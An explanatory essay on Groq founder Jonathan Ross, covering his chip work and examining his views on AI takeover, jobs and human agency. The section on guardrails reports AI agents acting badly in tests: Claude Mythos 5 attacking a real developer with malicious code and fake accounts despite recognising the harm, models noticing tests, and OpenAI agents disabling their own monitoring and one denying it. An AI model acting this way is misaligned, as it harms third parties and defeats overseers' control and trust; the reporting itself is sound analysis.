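# Jonathan Ross on AI Doom and Human Agency

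## Jonathan Ross, Groq and the record of his statements

Jonathan Ross is a chip designer who founded the AI hardware company Groq in 2016 and is now Chief Software Architect at Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips. He worries more about people losing their agency, meaning their ability to make the decisions that matter in their lives and societies, than about an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control that people cannot take back. "I'm worried that we will give our decision making authority over to AI," he told the podcast host Rana el Kaliouby in Masters of Scale's *With Groq, Jonathan Ross is taking AI inference to new speeds* in 2025.

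Nearly everything known about Ross's view comes from interviews, which are mostly about chips. The dangers of AI tend to come up in the last few minutes, when the host asks a broad question.

### From a side project at Google to Nvidia

Ross left high school without a diploma and found work as a programmer. He took classes at Hunter College in New York without enrolling. He then transferred to New York University, where he attended doctoral courses as an undergraduate, but he left without a degree. He told this story on stage to Chamath Palihapitiya, an early investor in Groq, in *Conversation with Groq CEO Jonathan Ross*. Someone he knew from the doctoral courses referred him to Google, where he built test systems for the advertising business.

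In 2012 Google's speech team had a model that transcribed speech better than people did, but Google could not afford to run it. By Ross's account, speech recognition alone would have required 20 to 40 new data centres at about a billion dollars each. Ross recalled in Turc's *An endless demand for compute* (2026) that he heard about the problem over lunch with the speech team and began working on it at night as a side project. He started by moving the model onto an FPGA, a chip whose circuits an engineer can reconfigure after manufacture. The work grew into the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip that Google built around matrix multiplication, the main arithmetic operation in neural networks. Two other Google teams were building AI chips at the same time, one of them led by a Turing Award winner. Nobody expected Ross's project to succeed, and a vice president paid for it out of leftover money.

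Ross's exact contribution to the TPU is hard to determine. The World Economic Forum's *Jonathan Ross* credits him with designing and implementing the core elements of the first chip, but Groq's *Jonathan Ross* has almost the same sentence, so both probably come from one text that his company supplied. Some interviewers call him the TPU's inventor, though he mostly speaks of a team.

He has also given more than one reason for leaving Google. He told Palihapitiya that big companies become political around a success, and that nothing from his next post, on a Google X team that thought up new ventures, went into production. He said he had "zero intention of building a chip", but chose hardware because companies were giving software and models away, while a rival would need four years to copy a chip. About a year later, he told el Kaliouby that another company had tried to recruit him so that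 Google would not be the only firm with such a chip, and that he had thought two owners were not much better than one. He had already given a similar reason in an older interview, Modern CTO's *Jonathan Ross*, where he said that after easing Google's shortage of computing power, his team wanted to ease everyone else's. Both motives were probably real, and he seems to have chosen which to emphasize based on his audience.

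Groq's name comes from a science fiction novel's verb for understanding something deeply, and the company is unrelated to Elon Musk's chatbot Grok. Groq started with $10 million and spent its first six months on a compiler, the software that turns a model into instructions for a chip, before designing the chip. The company nearly failed more than once. After language models became popular and a demonstration of one running on Groq's chips went viral, the company raised $640 million in August 2024, as Goldman (2024) reported in *Nvidia challenger Groq just raised $640 million for its AI chips*, and $750 million in September 2025, according to a Groq press release.

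Later in 2025, Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology in a deal worth about $20 billion, and Ross and other Groq leaders moved to Nvidia, as Prometheus Root's *Jonathan Ross* records. Groq continues as a cloud business. Adam Winter has been its chief executive since 2026, according to Groq's *From silicon to cloud*, although Liang (2026) still gave Ross that title in June, in *Groq CEO sees GPU and LPU as complementary as AI compute demand grows*.

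### Training, inference and the LPU

Training builds an AI model from data, and inference runs the finished model to get answers. In SiliconANGLE's *Inference vs. training* (2023), Ross compared training to compiling a program and inference to putting it into service. He added that training is an expense, while inference brings in revenue.

Training and inference also place different demands on a chip. A company that is training a model cares how many tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write) it can process in a month, and a delay of a hundred seconds in one batch makes no difference. In inference somebody is waiting, so the number of tokens produced every few milliseconds matters. Ross told Palihapitiya that a team at Google would spend all its compute (its chips and processing capacity) on training until the model was good enough to release. Then the compute used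 for training stayed the same while inference grew to ten or twenty times as much, which was more than the company could afford. He called this a "success disaster", and much of what he has since said about compute starts from this problem.

Groq developed the Language Processing Unit (LPU), a chip for fast inference. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip Nvidia is known for, keeps most of a model's parameters in memory outside the processor and has to fetch them repeatedly, which takes time and energy. An LPU uses no external memory. Groq spreads the model over hundreds or thousands of chips. Each chip keeps its share in fast on-chip memory, does its part of the calculation and passes the result on, as on an assembly line. The compiler fixes the timing of every operation in advance. Ross told the host of Modern CTO that if the compiler calculates that a program will take 43,517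 nanoseconds, the program takes exactly that long. This precision matters because one late chip would hold up all the others.

Ross's claims about the cost of LPUs have changed. In 2024 he said that an LPU produced tokens at about a tenth of the cost of a modern GPU. By June 2026 he was saying that GPUs have the lowest cost per token if they run slowly on very large batches of requests, and that LPUs are cheaper when speed is needed. Turc's transcript prints this answer under the interviewer's name, but Zhang Yaqi's Chinese transcript of the same conversation, in *Groq CEO谈“芯片架构”*, attributes it to Ross, and it only makes sense as his answer. Newer hardware may explain part of the change, but Ross had also gone from selling LPUs in competition with GPUs in 2024 to working for a company that sells them together in 2026.

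### The AlphaGo match

The episode that most shaped Ross's thinking took place in 2016. Google DeepMind had built AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and had announced a five-game match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. After a test game went badly, the AlphaGo team asked whether the TPU was as fast as they had heard, and engineers moved the program onto it over about thirty days. That version beat Lee four games to one.

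Afterwards, as Ross tells it, the two versions played each other. He gave Palihapitiya the numbers: 48 TPUs against 170 GPUs, with exactly the same software on both sides, and the TPUs won 99 games out of 100. He concluded that more compute at inference makes a fixed model better. The summary that accompanies Senra's *Leaving Google, Founding Groq & Building the Future of AI* (2026) puts the gain in Elo points, a rating scale for players, at 3,200 to 3,900. (It credits LPUs, evidently a slip for TPUs.) On the standard Elo formula, a player who is ahead by D points should score a share of

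1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

which for D = 700 is about 98 per cent. The two figures fit, then, though both come from Ross's recollection and neither counts as a check on the other.

The result is less strange than it looks from the chip counts. Ross told el Kaliouby that the TPU was ten times faster than any GPU of its day. If that held for AlphaGo, its 48 TPUs were equivalent to 480 GPUs, nearly three times what the other side had. AlphaGo could use the extra computing power because it chooses a move by searching through possible continuations and evaluating them with neural networks. The more continuations it evaluates before it has to move, the better its choice.

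Ross illustrates this with essay writing. Someone who must write an essay without using the backspace key will do badly. Picking the best of ten such essays helps a little, but one writer who can revise ten times will probably do a lot better. Ross gave Turc speech transcription as a second example. Slow chips have to cut the audio into short snippets to keep up with the speaker, which loses context, while a faster chip can process longer stretches and make fewer mistakes.

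This applies only to systems that can use the extra compute. A model that stops at its first answer will only give the same answer sooner. Ross has also read too much into the AlphaGo results. He told Modern CTO's host that the GPU version would have lost to Lee, because Lee won a game against the TPU version and the GPU version won only one in a hundred against it. Five games against Lee are too few to show that, and a program's results against another version of itself are a poor guide to how it would do against a person. The main lesson, that extra compute can make a model smarter, does not depend on this claim. Ross also draws a political conclusion from that lesson, that people with little compute get worse answers than people with a lot.

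### What Ross has said about risk, and where

Of the interviews that touch on AI's dangers, only Palihapitiya's and el Kaliouby's have complete public transcripts. Both transcripts are machine-generated and not fully corrected, but they are good enough to quote. Neither host pressed Ross hard on this subject, and Palihapitiya was an investor in Groq.

The written record is thinner elsewhere. In his show notes for *Risks, Rewards, and Building the Unicorn Chip Company Taking on Nvidia*, Ries quotes Ross on Groq's mission and discloses that Ries may be an investor in the companies he discusses. Video Highlight's *Compute is the New Oil", Leaving Google, Founding Groq, Agents, Bias/Control* is a machine summary of Ross's interview with the YouTube host Matthew Berman. It is somewhat useful for identifying the topics but not for Ross's exact wording. The agenda in 20VC's *Groq Founder, Jonathan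 Ross* (2025) lists "Biggest Fear" but does not include his answer.

| Date | Source | Form | On risk or agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undated | Groq, reposting EE Times | Written interview | "Complacency" as technology's biggest threat |
| 30 November 2023 | SiliconANGLE, from theCUBE | Article with quotations | Dictatorships, and not AI taking over, as the threat to agency |
| Spring 2024 | *Conversation with Groq CEO Jonathan Ross* | Complete machine transcript | Language models as a telescope for the mind |
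| Spring 2024 | Video Highlight, on Berman's interview | Machine summary | Hopes, fears and control over algorithms |
| Late 2024 | Ries | Show notes | Many voices, no control by a few |
| 2025 | Masters of Scale | Complete machine transcript | Handing decisions to AI |
| 29 September 2025 | 20VC | Agenda | "Biggest Fear", answer not given |
| June 2026 | Turc; Zhang | Partial transcripts | Mainly chips and demand for compute |
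| 5 July 2026 | Senra | Partial transcript | Mainly leadership and the Nvidia deal |

Some of these dates are inferences. Ross told Palihapitiya that Groq had 75,000 developers a little over thirty days after opening its developer console. The summary of Berman's interview gives 70,000 after four weeks, so the two conversations were probably days apart. Nvidia had announced its B200 chip a few weeks earlier, which puts both in the spring of 2024.

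At least two more recordings belong in the list. Techdirt's podcast *AI Is Going To Change More Than You Realize* is from the same week as the theCUBE interview. Metacast has the chapter list of what appears to be an earlier 20VC episode, from February 2025, with chapters on scaling, chip supply and the cost of inference.

The "Complacency" answer is the hardest to date and interpret. Asked what threat technology poses to society, Ross gave only that word. He was probably speaking in the early 2020s, because in the same interview he calls himself "still a relatively new CEO" and recommends a book published in 2020. Prometheus Root dates the interview to 2024, but it also describes the interview as being about inference and latency, when it is about books, mentors and leadership, so its date may be unreliable. One word is not enough to establish what Ross meant. His later remarks suggest a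 warning against letting machines decide, but he could as easily have meant complacency about technology's dangers, or something else.

A 2024 Groq job advert contains the phrase "an AI economy powered by human agency". The company's current page under Winter does not mention agency. On Bluesky, Ross described his mission as doubling the world's AI compute by 2027.

Ross gives no probability of catastrophe in either of the complete transcripts. He also answers no specific argument that AI could cause human extinction, but neither host put one to him. Palihapitiya asked what people should think about the future of AI, and Ross replied with the telescope analogy. El Kaliouby asked about safety, and he talked about Chinese models, political bias and guardrails. No probability or rebuttal is known from his other published remarks, but his answer about his biggest fear could contain one, as could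 the rest of the 2026 interviews. Without an account, a visitor to the transcript site can read only about 14 of the 30 minutes of Turc's interview and 16 of the 71 minutes of Senra's.

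## Why Ross worries less about AI takeover and job loss

In the Masters of Scale interview, Ross said he worried less about AI takeover and job loss than about how people would find a purpose once they no longer had to work. He did not say why, but answers he gave between 2023 and 2025 to questions about fear, safety, guardrails and employment suggest likely reasons. His answers about employment directly address job loss. He did not offer the others as arguments against a takeover, so applying them to that worry is an inference.

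### The telescope

In *Conversation with Groq CEO Jonathan Ross*, Ross compared the fear of AI to the trouble Galileo ran into when he spoke with Palihapitiya. The telescope showed that humanity was much smaller than it wanted to believe, and better telescopes made this harder to deny. Ross called large language models "the telescope for the mind" and said they show that intelligence is larger than we are, which is frightening. But people got used to the larger universe and came to find it beautiful, and he expects the same to happen with intelligence. According to Video Highlight, he made the same comparison when he and Berman discussed fears about generative AI.

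Ross also said, wrongly, that Galileo invented the telescope. Hans Lipperhey, a spectacle maker in the Dutch Republic, applied for a patent on one in 1608, and Galileo built improved versions the next year after hearing of the device. The Roman Inquisition condemned Galileo in 1633 for defending Copernicus's theory that the Earth moves around the Sun, not for the telescope itself. The mistake barely weakens Ross's analogy, because people were still resisting a claim about their place in the universe.

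The analogy does address one real fear. Someone who spent twenty years learning to translate may feel diminished when a machine does it in seconds, even if she keeps her job, but that feeling may well fade with time.

But an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, changes things, while a telescope only reveals what is already there. Ross uses agents himself, and he told Senra in *Leaving Google, Founding Groq & Building the Future of AI* that he had needed phone numbers for several of them and had to prove to the provider that he was human. He would rather have given the agents a budget, which they would have spent without his knowing.

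Ross's analogy does not address what AI systems might do, which is what people who fear a takeover are afraid of. He predicts that people will stop being afraid of AI, but that could happen whether or not AI had become safe. Even if he is right, we would learn little about how dangerous it is.

### Playing offense

In 2023 Ross told theCUBE, as SiliconANGLE reported, that people think about AI safety too defensively, as a matter of stopping bad things. He had talked to an AI safety expert that morning, and they had agreed that "we need to play offense". He asked his hosts to imagine somebody typing a query that turns negative, and the model replying that the question is less simple than it looks and suggesting they think it over. Ross believes nuance would resolve much of the strife between people, and that AI can supply it when someone is about to do something bad. He expressed a similar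 hope in an interview with Future in Review, where he talked about AI moderating human interactions.

Suppose a man asks a model to help him write an anonymous letter to his neighbour's employer, falsely accusing the neighbour of theft. If the model only refuses, he can still write the letter himself. The kind of model Ross describes asks what happened, and the man says that he and his neighbour have been fighting over a fence for a year. The model points out that the letter could get an innocent man fired and the writer taken to court, and offers to draft a message about the fence instead. If the man is angry but not determined, this might dissuade him, which would do more good than a refusal.

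Playing offense would do little against someone who has made up his mind. He can claim that the letter is for a novel, or switch to an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and retrain it not to argue. This is a particular problem for Ross because he told el Kaliouby that open models always win. His method also needs a person to persuade. When an AI agent does damage in the middle of a task, there may be no user with bad intentions, so the method mainly addresses misuse and would do little against a takeover.

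Somebody also has to decide which queries are going to a negative place. If the man wanted help organizing a strike or leaving a strict religious community, the same patient reply about subtlety and nuance could pressure him to give up. In his theCUBE interview, Ross named dictatorships and "people trying to influence" as the threat to human agency, and in 2025 he warned that the Chinese Communist Party could train a model to recommend a candidate in an election. But a model persuasive enough to stop the false accusation is probably persuasive enough to sway voters too.

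We can distinguish the two cases by asking whether the model argues openly and leaves the decision to the user. The man with the fence knows that the model disagrees with him, and he can still write his letter. Ross seems to have something like this in mind. According to Video Highlight, he told Berman that algorithms should help people decide without replacing their decisions. This is only a partial safeguard, because a user can judge the arguments in his own conversation but cannot see whether the model is nudging millions of other people in the same direction.

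### Do guardrails get easier as models get smarter?

When el Kaliouby asked how to build guardrails into models, Ross said he suspected that this gets "easier, the smarter the models get". Models first learn from the internet, where the writing is often crude. With more training and a little fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), he said, they start to act like rational, intelligent entities and treat things with more nuance. OODA Loop's *Nvidia rival Groq makes a bold prediction on what's next for AI* also quotes him as saying that language models will always make mistakes, but "fewer and fewer".

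This argument has some merit. A weak model may refuse to discuss bleach at all, while a stronger one can tell a question about cleaning from one about poisoning. Strong models can also do some of the supervising. In 2026 Anthropic searched its records for security tests in which its Claude models had reached the open internet by mistake. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, far more than its staff could have read, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar severity.

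Ross's argument is mostly about understanding, but a model can understand a rule without following it, and a model that understands its overseers well is also better able to get around them. The evidence from 2026 bears on whether models that understand more also behave better.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran 122 attempts at two cybersecurity challenges between 25 and 28 July 2026. Agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 instances, according to AISI's technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of the 19, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. Among other things, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI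 found no real-world harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

AISI later replayed the scenario and published the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, yet when asked separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. This result is the most damaging to Ross's argument because the model could recognize the harm and attacked anyway.

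AISI also found that newer Claude models attacked less, as Ross would have predicted. However, they wrote more often that they were in a test, and a model may behave better when it identifies its situation as a test. Newer models also differ from older ones in training as well as intelligence. The improvement is good news, but it is hard to tell how much of it would carry over to real work or how much is due to greater intelligence.

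The setting was also harsher than ordinary use. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the model was running without its cyber safeguards and that the testers had deliberately given it internet access. AISI itself said that the conditions do not reflect commercial use. In an earlier AISI evaluation that was closer to everyday work, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used four frontier models as coding assistants inside an AI lab and found no confirmed attempts to sabotage safety research.

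By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had also published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. (The match with AISI's 19 is a coincidence.) A few days later, the company described two more cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of these agents then falsely denied it. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that OpenAI thought this could be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

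We don't know how many tasks the agents completed properly, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases, let alone say whether it rises or falls as models improve. But the cases do show a kind of work that Ross left out. The developer of a capable agent has to guard against the agent switching off its own monitoring, which a chatbot that only answers questions cannot do. None of these incidents came close to a takeover, and the arguments about extinction mostly concern more capable systems. Still, Ross's "easier" is a much better description of what models understand than of what agents do.

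### The case for labour shortages

Ross told el Kaliouby that AI will cause "enormous labor shortages", a stronger claim than that of many AI optimists, who say it will not destroy too many jobs. The agenda of his September 2025 interview with 20VC likewise includes an item on AI leading to "Too Many Not Too Few Jobs". He expects better services to increase demand, AI to create new occupations, and falling prices to let people work less.

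Ross uses a call centre as his example of rising demand. An acquaintance believed that AI would take all customer support jobs, because he had just had an excellent call in which AI did everything until a human checked the result. Ross asked how often he normally called support. The man said he never did because it was a terrible experience, but he would call more often if it were always like this. Ross concluded that businesses would spend more on support even if humans handled a smaller part of each call.

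Whether that creates work for people depends on how many more calls there are. The human hours a call centre needs are the number of calls multiplied by the human time per call. If AI removes a share s of the human time in each call, then the number of calls has to grow by a factor of

1 / (1 − s)

just to keep the hours the same. With half of the human time gone, calls must double. With 80 per cent gone they must rise fivefold, and with 95 per cent gone, twentyfold. Economists call the strength of this response the elasticity of demand, and Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, name it as one of the things that decide whether higher productivity raises or lowers employment. A fivefold rise seems a lot to expect of customer support. Airline passengers may change their flights more often when it is easy, but they still need a reason to.

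Ross's view on jobs is more plausible if AI mainly helps workers. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) cites research in which AI assistance helped support workers resolve 15 per cent more issues per hour. Demand would then have to grow by only 15 per cent to keep everyone employed. AI could also bring in customers from abroad. Fortune (2026) describes earlier research in which automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5 per cent. The economist Emma Harrington told the magazine that something similar may now be happening with labour.

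Two of Ross's other views make his call-centre story harder to believe. The human in that story was there to catch errors, but Ross expects models to make fewer and fewer of them. He also told el Kaliouby that AI hardware could almost match minimum-wage workers on cost, so a business that spends more on support may well spend it on chips. In *An endless demand for compute* he argued that as AI gets cheaper, people will use so much more of it that total spending will rise (Jevons paradox). That may be true, but demand for AI can grow without increasing demand for workers.

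### What has happened to call centres

In October 2026 the workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that worldwide call centre headcount was 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight were lower than a year earlier, and the most recent fall was the steepest. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call centres grew in step with other office work until ChatGPT appeared, then fell behind.

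This is the opposite of a labour shortage in the industry Ross chose as his example, though it is not a collapse and AI may not be the only cause.

Figures from the Philippines fit Ross's view better. Contact centres and related business services there added roughly 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million, according to industry figures in The Straits Times. But Philippine jobs could grow while global employment falls, for instance if companies in rich countries are moving work to cheaper places. The figures also cover more than call centres and stop at the end of 2025. According to the same article, hiring might have been stronger without automation.

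Job losses are just as hard to attribute. Jamaica's outsourcing sector shrank by a third in two years, to about 40,000 jobs. But the head of the industry association blamed low productivity, a hurricane and a lack of available workers, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts* (2026).

Revelio Labs also looked at where call-centre workers in middle-income countries go when they change jobs. Half move to other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. Only 10.8 per cent move into technical support, customer success, software or data, where median pay is 7 to 13 per cent higher.

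### New occupations and cheaper living

Ross argues that new occupations emerge over time. There were no software engineers a hundred years ago, he says, yet the people who would have done that job were not idle. He named prompt engineering as a job that AI had already created, and he expects anyone who can speak to be able to start a business, which would open up opportunities for billions of people in Africa and India. Past experience supports his argument. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that people stayed employed and real wages rose in earlier waves of technology because human abilities are so general that when a machine took over one task, people could do another.

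AI might also be able to do the new tasks. A loom could not learn software engineering, but a general AI model might learn a new occupation as quickly as people do. Ross's telescope analogy makes this problem worse for him, because if intelligence is so much larger than we are, and machines can have it, he needs to explain why the new jobs would go to people.

Finally, Ross argues that AI will lower prices so much that many people will work part-time or retire early, leaving employers short of staff. Lower prices could let people with savings or a secure income retire early, but people who had lost their wages would need money from somewhere else, and Ross did not explain where it would come from. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla also expects a hugely deflationary economy, but concludes that most of the $15 trillion that labour contributes to US GDP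 will disappear.

The US does not yet have a general labour shortage, and people are not leaving work in large numbers because life has become cheap. In a general shortage, employers would normally have to raise pay, but in November 2026 pay was falling behind prices. *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) put inflation near 4 per cent and the annual rise in average hourly earnings at 3.0 per cent. Unemployment was low, at 4.0 per cent, but one economist Carbonaro quotes attributed the tight market to an ageing workforce and immigration. The share of adults working or looking for work was 61.8 per cent and had changed little since January, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026).

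### The wider US job market

In the best recent study of AI and employment across the US economy, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from the payroll company ADP for a fixed group of firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by how much of the work a language model could affect. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6 per cent in the whole sample and about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth. These figures support Ross against the claim that AI has already caused mass unemployment.

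Young workers have done worse. Since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grown by about 10 per cent in the other three. If the exposed occupations had kept pace with the others, they would now have 110 young workers for every 100 they had then. They have 89, which is 19 per cent fewer. The shortfall was 15 per cent a year earlier. It comes mostly from firms hiring fewer young people, and it is concentrated in occupations where AI tends to do the task itself. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

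Critics attribute the employment gap for young workers to interest rates and earlier overhiring by technology companies, as Fortune (2026) reported in June. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked and remains when they leave out technology firms. But they do not claim to have shown that AI caused it. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, and that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

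Even a firm causal result would be little evidence of whether Ross is right in the long run, because the jobs AI might create do not exist yet and employers are still working out how to use the models they have. Brookings calls findings from current data "weak signals about the future". A company that hires fewer graduates this year might hire more later to run a larger business, or might never need them again, and its payroll today would look the same in either case.

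## How human agency could be lost, and cheap compute as Groq's answer

Ross uses "human agency" to mean at least three things that people could lose: the ability to compete with rivals who have far more compute, the freedom to form political opinions without a government shaping them through AI, and the habit of making important decisions for oneself. He moves between these meanings without saying so, and he offers one remedy for all of them, which is to give everyone access to AI.

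Ross told Masters of Scale that Groq's mission is "to drive the cost of compute to zero". Businesses pay but small users don't, much as a hotel lets guests charge their phones for free but would bill anyone who plugged in a data centre. He described a more ambitious goal to Ries, saying Groq would "produce most of the world's AI compute" so that many voices had a say, rather than a few entities having control.

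### Rivals with more compute

Ross asks us to imagine having a thousand PhD students on demand to solve a problem while a competitor has none. Suppose two engineering firms are bidding to build a bridge. One can afford to run a thousand AI agents for a week, testing designs and checking costs, and the other can afford one model for an hour. If extra compute improves the answer, as Ross concluded from AlphaGo, the first firm will usually win. It can then spend the profit on more compute and win the next contract too. The second firm's decisions no longer affect what gets built, even though nobody has forced it to do anything.

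Ross wanted to fix a real shortage. He told el Kaliouby that some customers were waiting as long as a year for GPUs they had already paid for. In 2024 he told Palihapitiya that Nvidia had bought up years of future supply of the fast memory, cables and other parts a competitor would need. Groq avoided that bottleneck by using an older manufacturing process and no external memory.

Cheaper compute would let the second firm do work it could not afford before. It would not necessarily close the gap. If the firms have budgets B₁ and B₂ and compute costs p per unit, the ratio of what they can buy is

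(B₁/p) / (B₂/p) = B₁/B₂

and the price cancels out. A tenfold price cut gives both firms ten times as much. The gap then matters less only where extra compute stops helping. A hundredth check of a simple tax return adds nothing, but in a lawsuit or a bidding war the richer side may keep its advantage at any price.

Ross's stated goal was "equivalent access", which low prices alone cannot deliver. A free allowance helps people with no budget more than low prices do, but Groq starts charging at the volumes a business needs, where the thousand PhD students would be competing. Equivalent access also requires a good model to run on the cheap chips. If a company keeps the best model to itself, everyone else gets cheap access to the second best. Ross answers that open models always win, so his remedy for concentration depends on that prediction.

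### Political steering and DeepSeek

Ross told theCUBE in 2023 that dictatorships threatened human agency, but he gave no example of how. He gave one in 2025, when el Kaliouby said she did not know whether to trust DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had released a strong open-weight model. Ross distinguished between two dangers.

The first is where the data goes. Ross said a Chinese company cannot refuse a request from the Chinese Communist Party, so users should assume the party can read anything they type into DeepSeek's own service, with their names attached. American hosting solves this because Groq can load the published model onto its own chips, answer the question there and delete the question afterwards. He said David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had recommended Groq as one of the American companies to use for this reason.

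The second danger is bias the model has learned. Ross said that Chinese models give the Chinese Communist Party's line on Tiananmen Square and the Uyghurs, but he was more worried about deliberate bias, such as a model that gives users reasons to vote for the party's preferred candidate. Moving the model to an American server does not remove the bias, because the model's parameters stay the same. Cheap hosting would also bring a biased model to more people.

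A model that openly recommended a candidate would probably cause a scandal. A subtler model might only describe one candidate's tax plan by its benefits and the other's by its costs. Cheap compute can help expose this slant. A researcher could measure it by asking an open-weight model ten thousand matched questions about the two candidates, and a voter could compare answers from several models, though most voters will not do this unless they already suspect bias. Cheap compute also makes it cheaper for propagandists to write a different message for every voter. And a dictatorship can block its citizens from using a foreign cloud service, however little it charges.

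### Handing over decisions

Ross's third worry is that people could lose their agency even without a rival or a dictator. He compared a society that no longer has to work to the children of rich parents, who have a trust fund and could sit on a couch all day, but lack a mission and a sense of purpose. In the same answer, he said that people will hand their decisions to AI "because decisions are hard".

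Loss of purpose and loss of control can occur separately. The heir on the couch may make all his own decisions and still see no point in them, while a busy doctor with a strong sense of purpose may let an AI system choose her investments, holidays and children's school. Compute has little to do with the heir's problem, except that cheap AI may put more people in his position.

Ross proposed that people delegate simple decisions, since they can make only so many in a day, but keep the important ones. He delegates readily himself. In *Leaving Google, Founding Groq & Building the Future of AI*, he said that he sometimes tells waiters to bring whatever they think is best, and that he has not had a driver's licence since he was 18 because he would rather spend the time thinking.

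Those cases fit his rule easily, but his morning news briefing is less clear. An AI system researches the news, reduces it to headlines and answers his follow-up questions. Choosing the headlines influences what he will ask about, even though it looks like a simple task. He told Senra that success in the AI age will depend on asking the right questions.

Ross has also seen delegation go wrong. In Groq's early years he gave a lot of freedom to people who could not work without direction, and he thinks learning to manage set the company back three or four years. He could see the problem because work stopped, but someone who delegates to a competent AI system may get no such warning.

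Cheap compute probably makes all this worse. People tend to save lawyers and therapists for serious matters because they cost money and take time, but they can ask a free, instant adviser about anything. Ross expects lower prices to increase the use of AI. In *An endless demand for compute* he attributes the explosion in usage to "AI using AI using AI", meaning one human instruction can set off a long series of choices by machines. Most of those choices are trivial, such as which file to open. Ross says speed matters most in this kind of work, since a person can wait a second or two for a reply, but an agent sits idle until it arrives. The LPU is therefore most useful for tasks with the least human involvement.

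### Delegation in Claude conversations

The best evidence on how people hand decisions to AI comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The software used for the analysis reported patterns without showing researchers the conversations. One Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three risks: that the user would come to believe something false, adopt Claude's moral judgements in place of their own, or let Claude take over decisions and actions that depend on personal values.

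More than 95 per cent of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's rating. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a rating of "moderate" counts as agreeing with a rating of "severe".

Severe cases were rare. Anthropic puts them at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for moral judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. The figure for actions is closest to Ross's worry, but "severe" here means that someone hands over many decisions across different parts of life. His description is nearer to the "moderate" rating, which covers handing over significant but isolated decisions. About 1 in 113 conversations received that rating. Moderate and severe cases together came to 13,172 conversations. At the same rate, 100 million conversations a day, a volume that Sharma and colleagues use for illustration, would include almost 900,000 such cases.

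Many of these users wanted help with relationships. Claude wrote their romantic messages word for word, including the emojis, and told them how many hours to wait before sending them. The users then came back for the next message. Some regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". Signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018 per cent of all conversations. This is probably an undercount, since people who regret a message may never tell Claude.

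The ratings support Ross's explanation that people give up decisions willingly. Conversations with moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share fell below average only when there were signs that users had already acted against their values or adopted moral judgements that were not their own. Anthropic describes these users as "voluntarily ceding" their agency. This gives AI companies an awkward incentive, because training models to please users may also train them to take over users' decisions.

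In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, risky ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not determine why. The mix of people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

None of this measures the effect of price, but the researchers did find distress about message limits among the most dependent users, some of whom asked Claude whether to shower or eat first. Companies set such limits partly because compute is expensive. Free compute might remove one of the few things that interrupt these conversations.

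The study also uses a narrower definition of harm than Ross does. Under that definition, someone who lets Claude choose his career is not harmed if the career suits his values. Ross thinks people should keep making important decisions themselves, so he would probably object even if Claude chose well. The data covers private chats with one company's model, so it doesn't show how often employers or governments hand decisions to AI.

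### Should one company supply most of the compute?

Ross wanted to prevent control by a few entities by having one company, his own, make most of the world's AI compute. The goal and the method are in tension but could be compatible. An electricity company can supply every home in a city without deciding how people use the power. Similarly, if Groq had sold to everybody on the same terms, thousands of small firms could have competed using its chips.

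But a dominant supplier can raise prices, drop customers or give in to a government, and customers with no alternative have to accept it. Electricity companies usually have regulators for this reason. When he spoke to el Kaliouby, Ross did not mention any rule that would hold Groq to its mission. He had also told theCUBE that Groq needed to be essential to AI infrastructure "to help guide that", according to SiliconANGLE, and a company that guides how people use AI is more than a neutral utility. A single company with most of the world's supply is also a strange solution given Ross's own reason for starting Groq, which was that two owners of advanced AI chips are hardly better than one.

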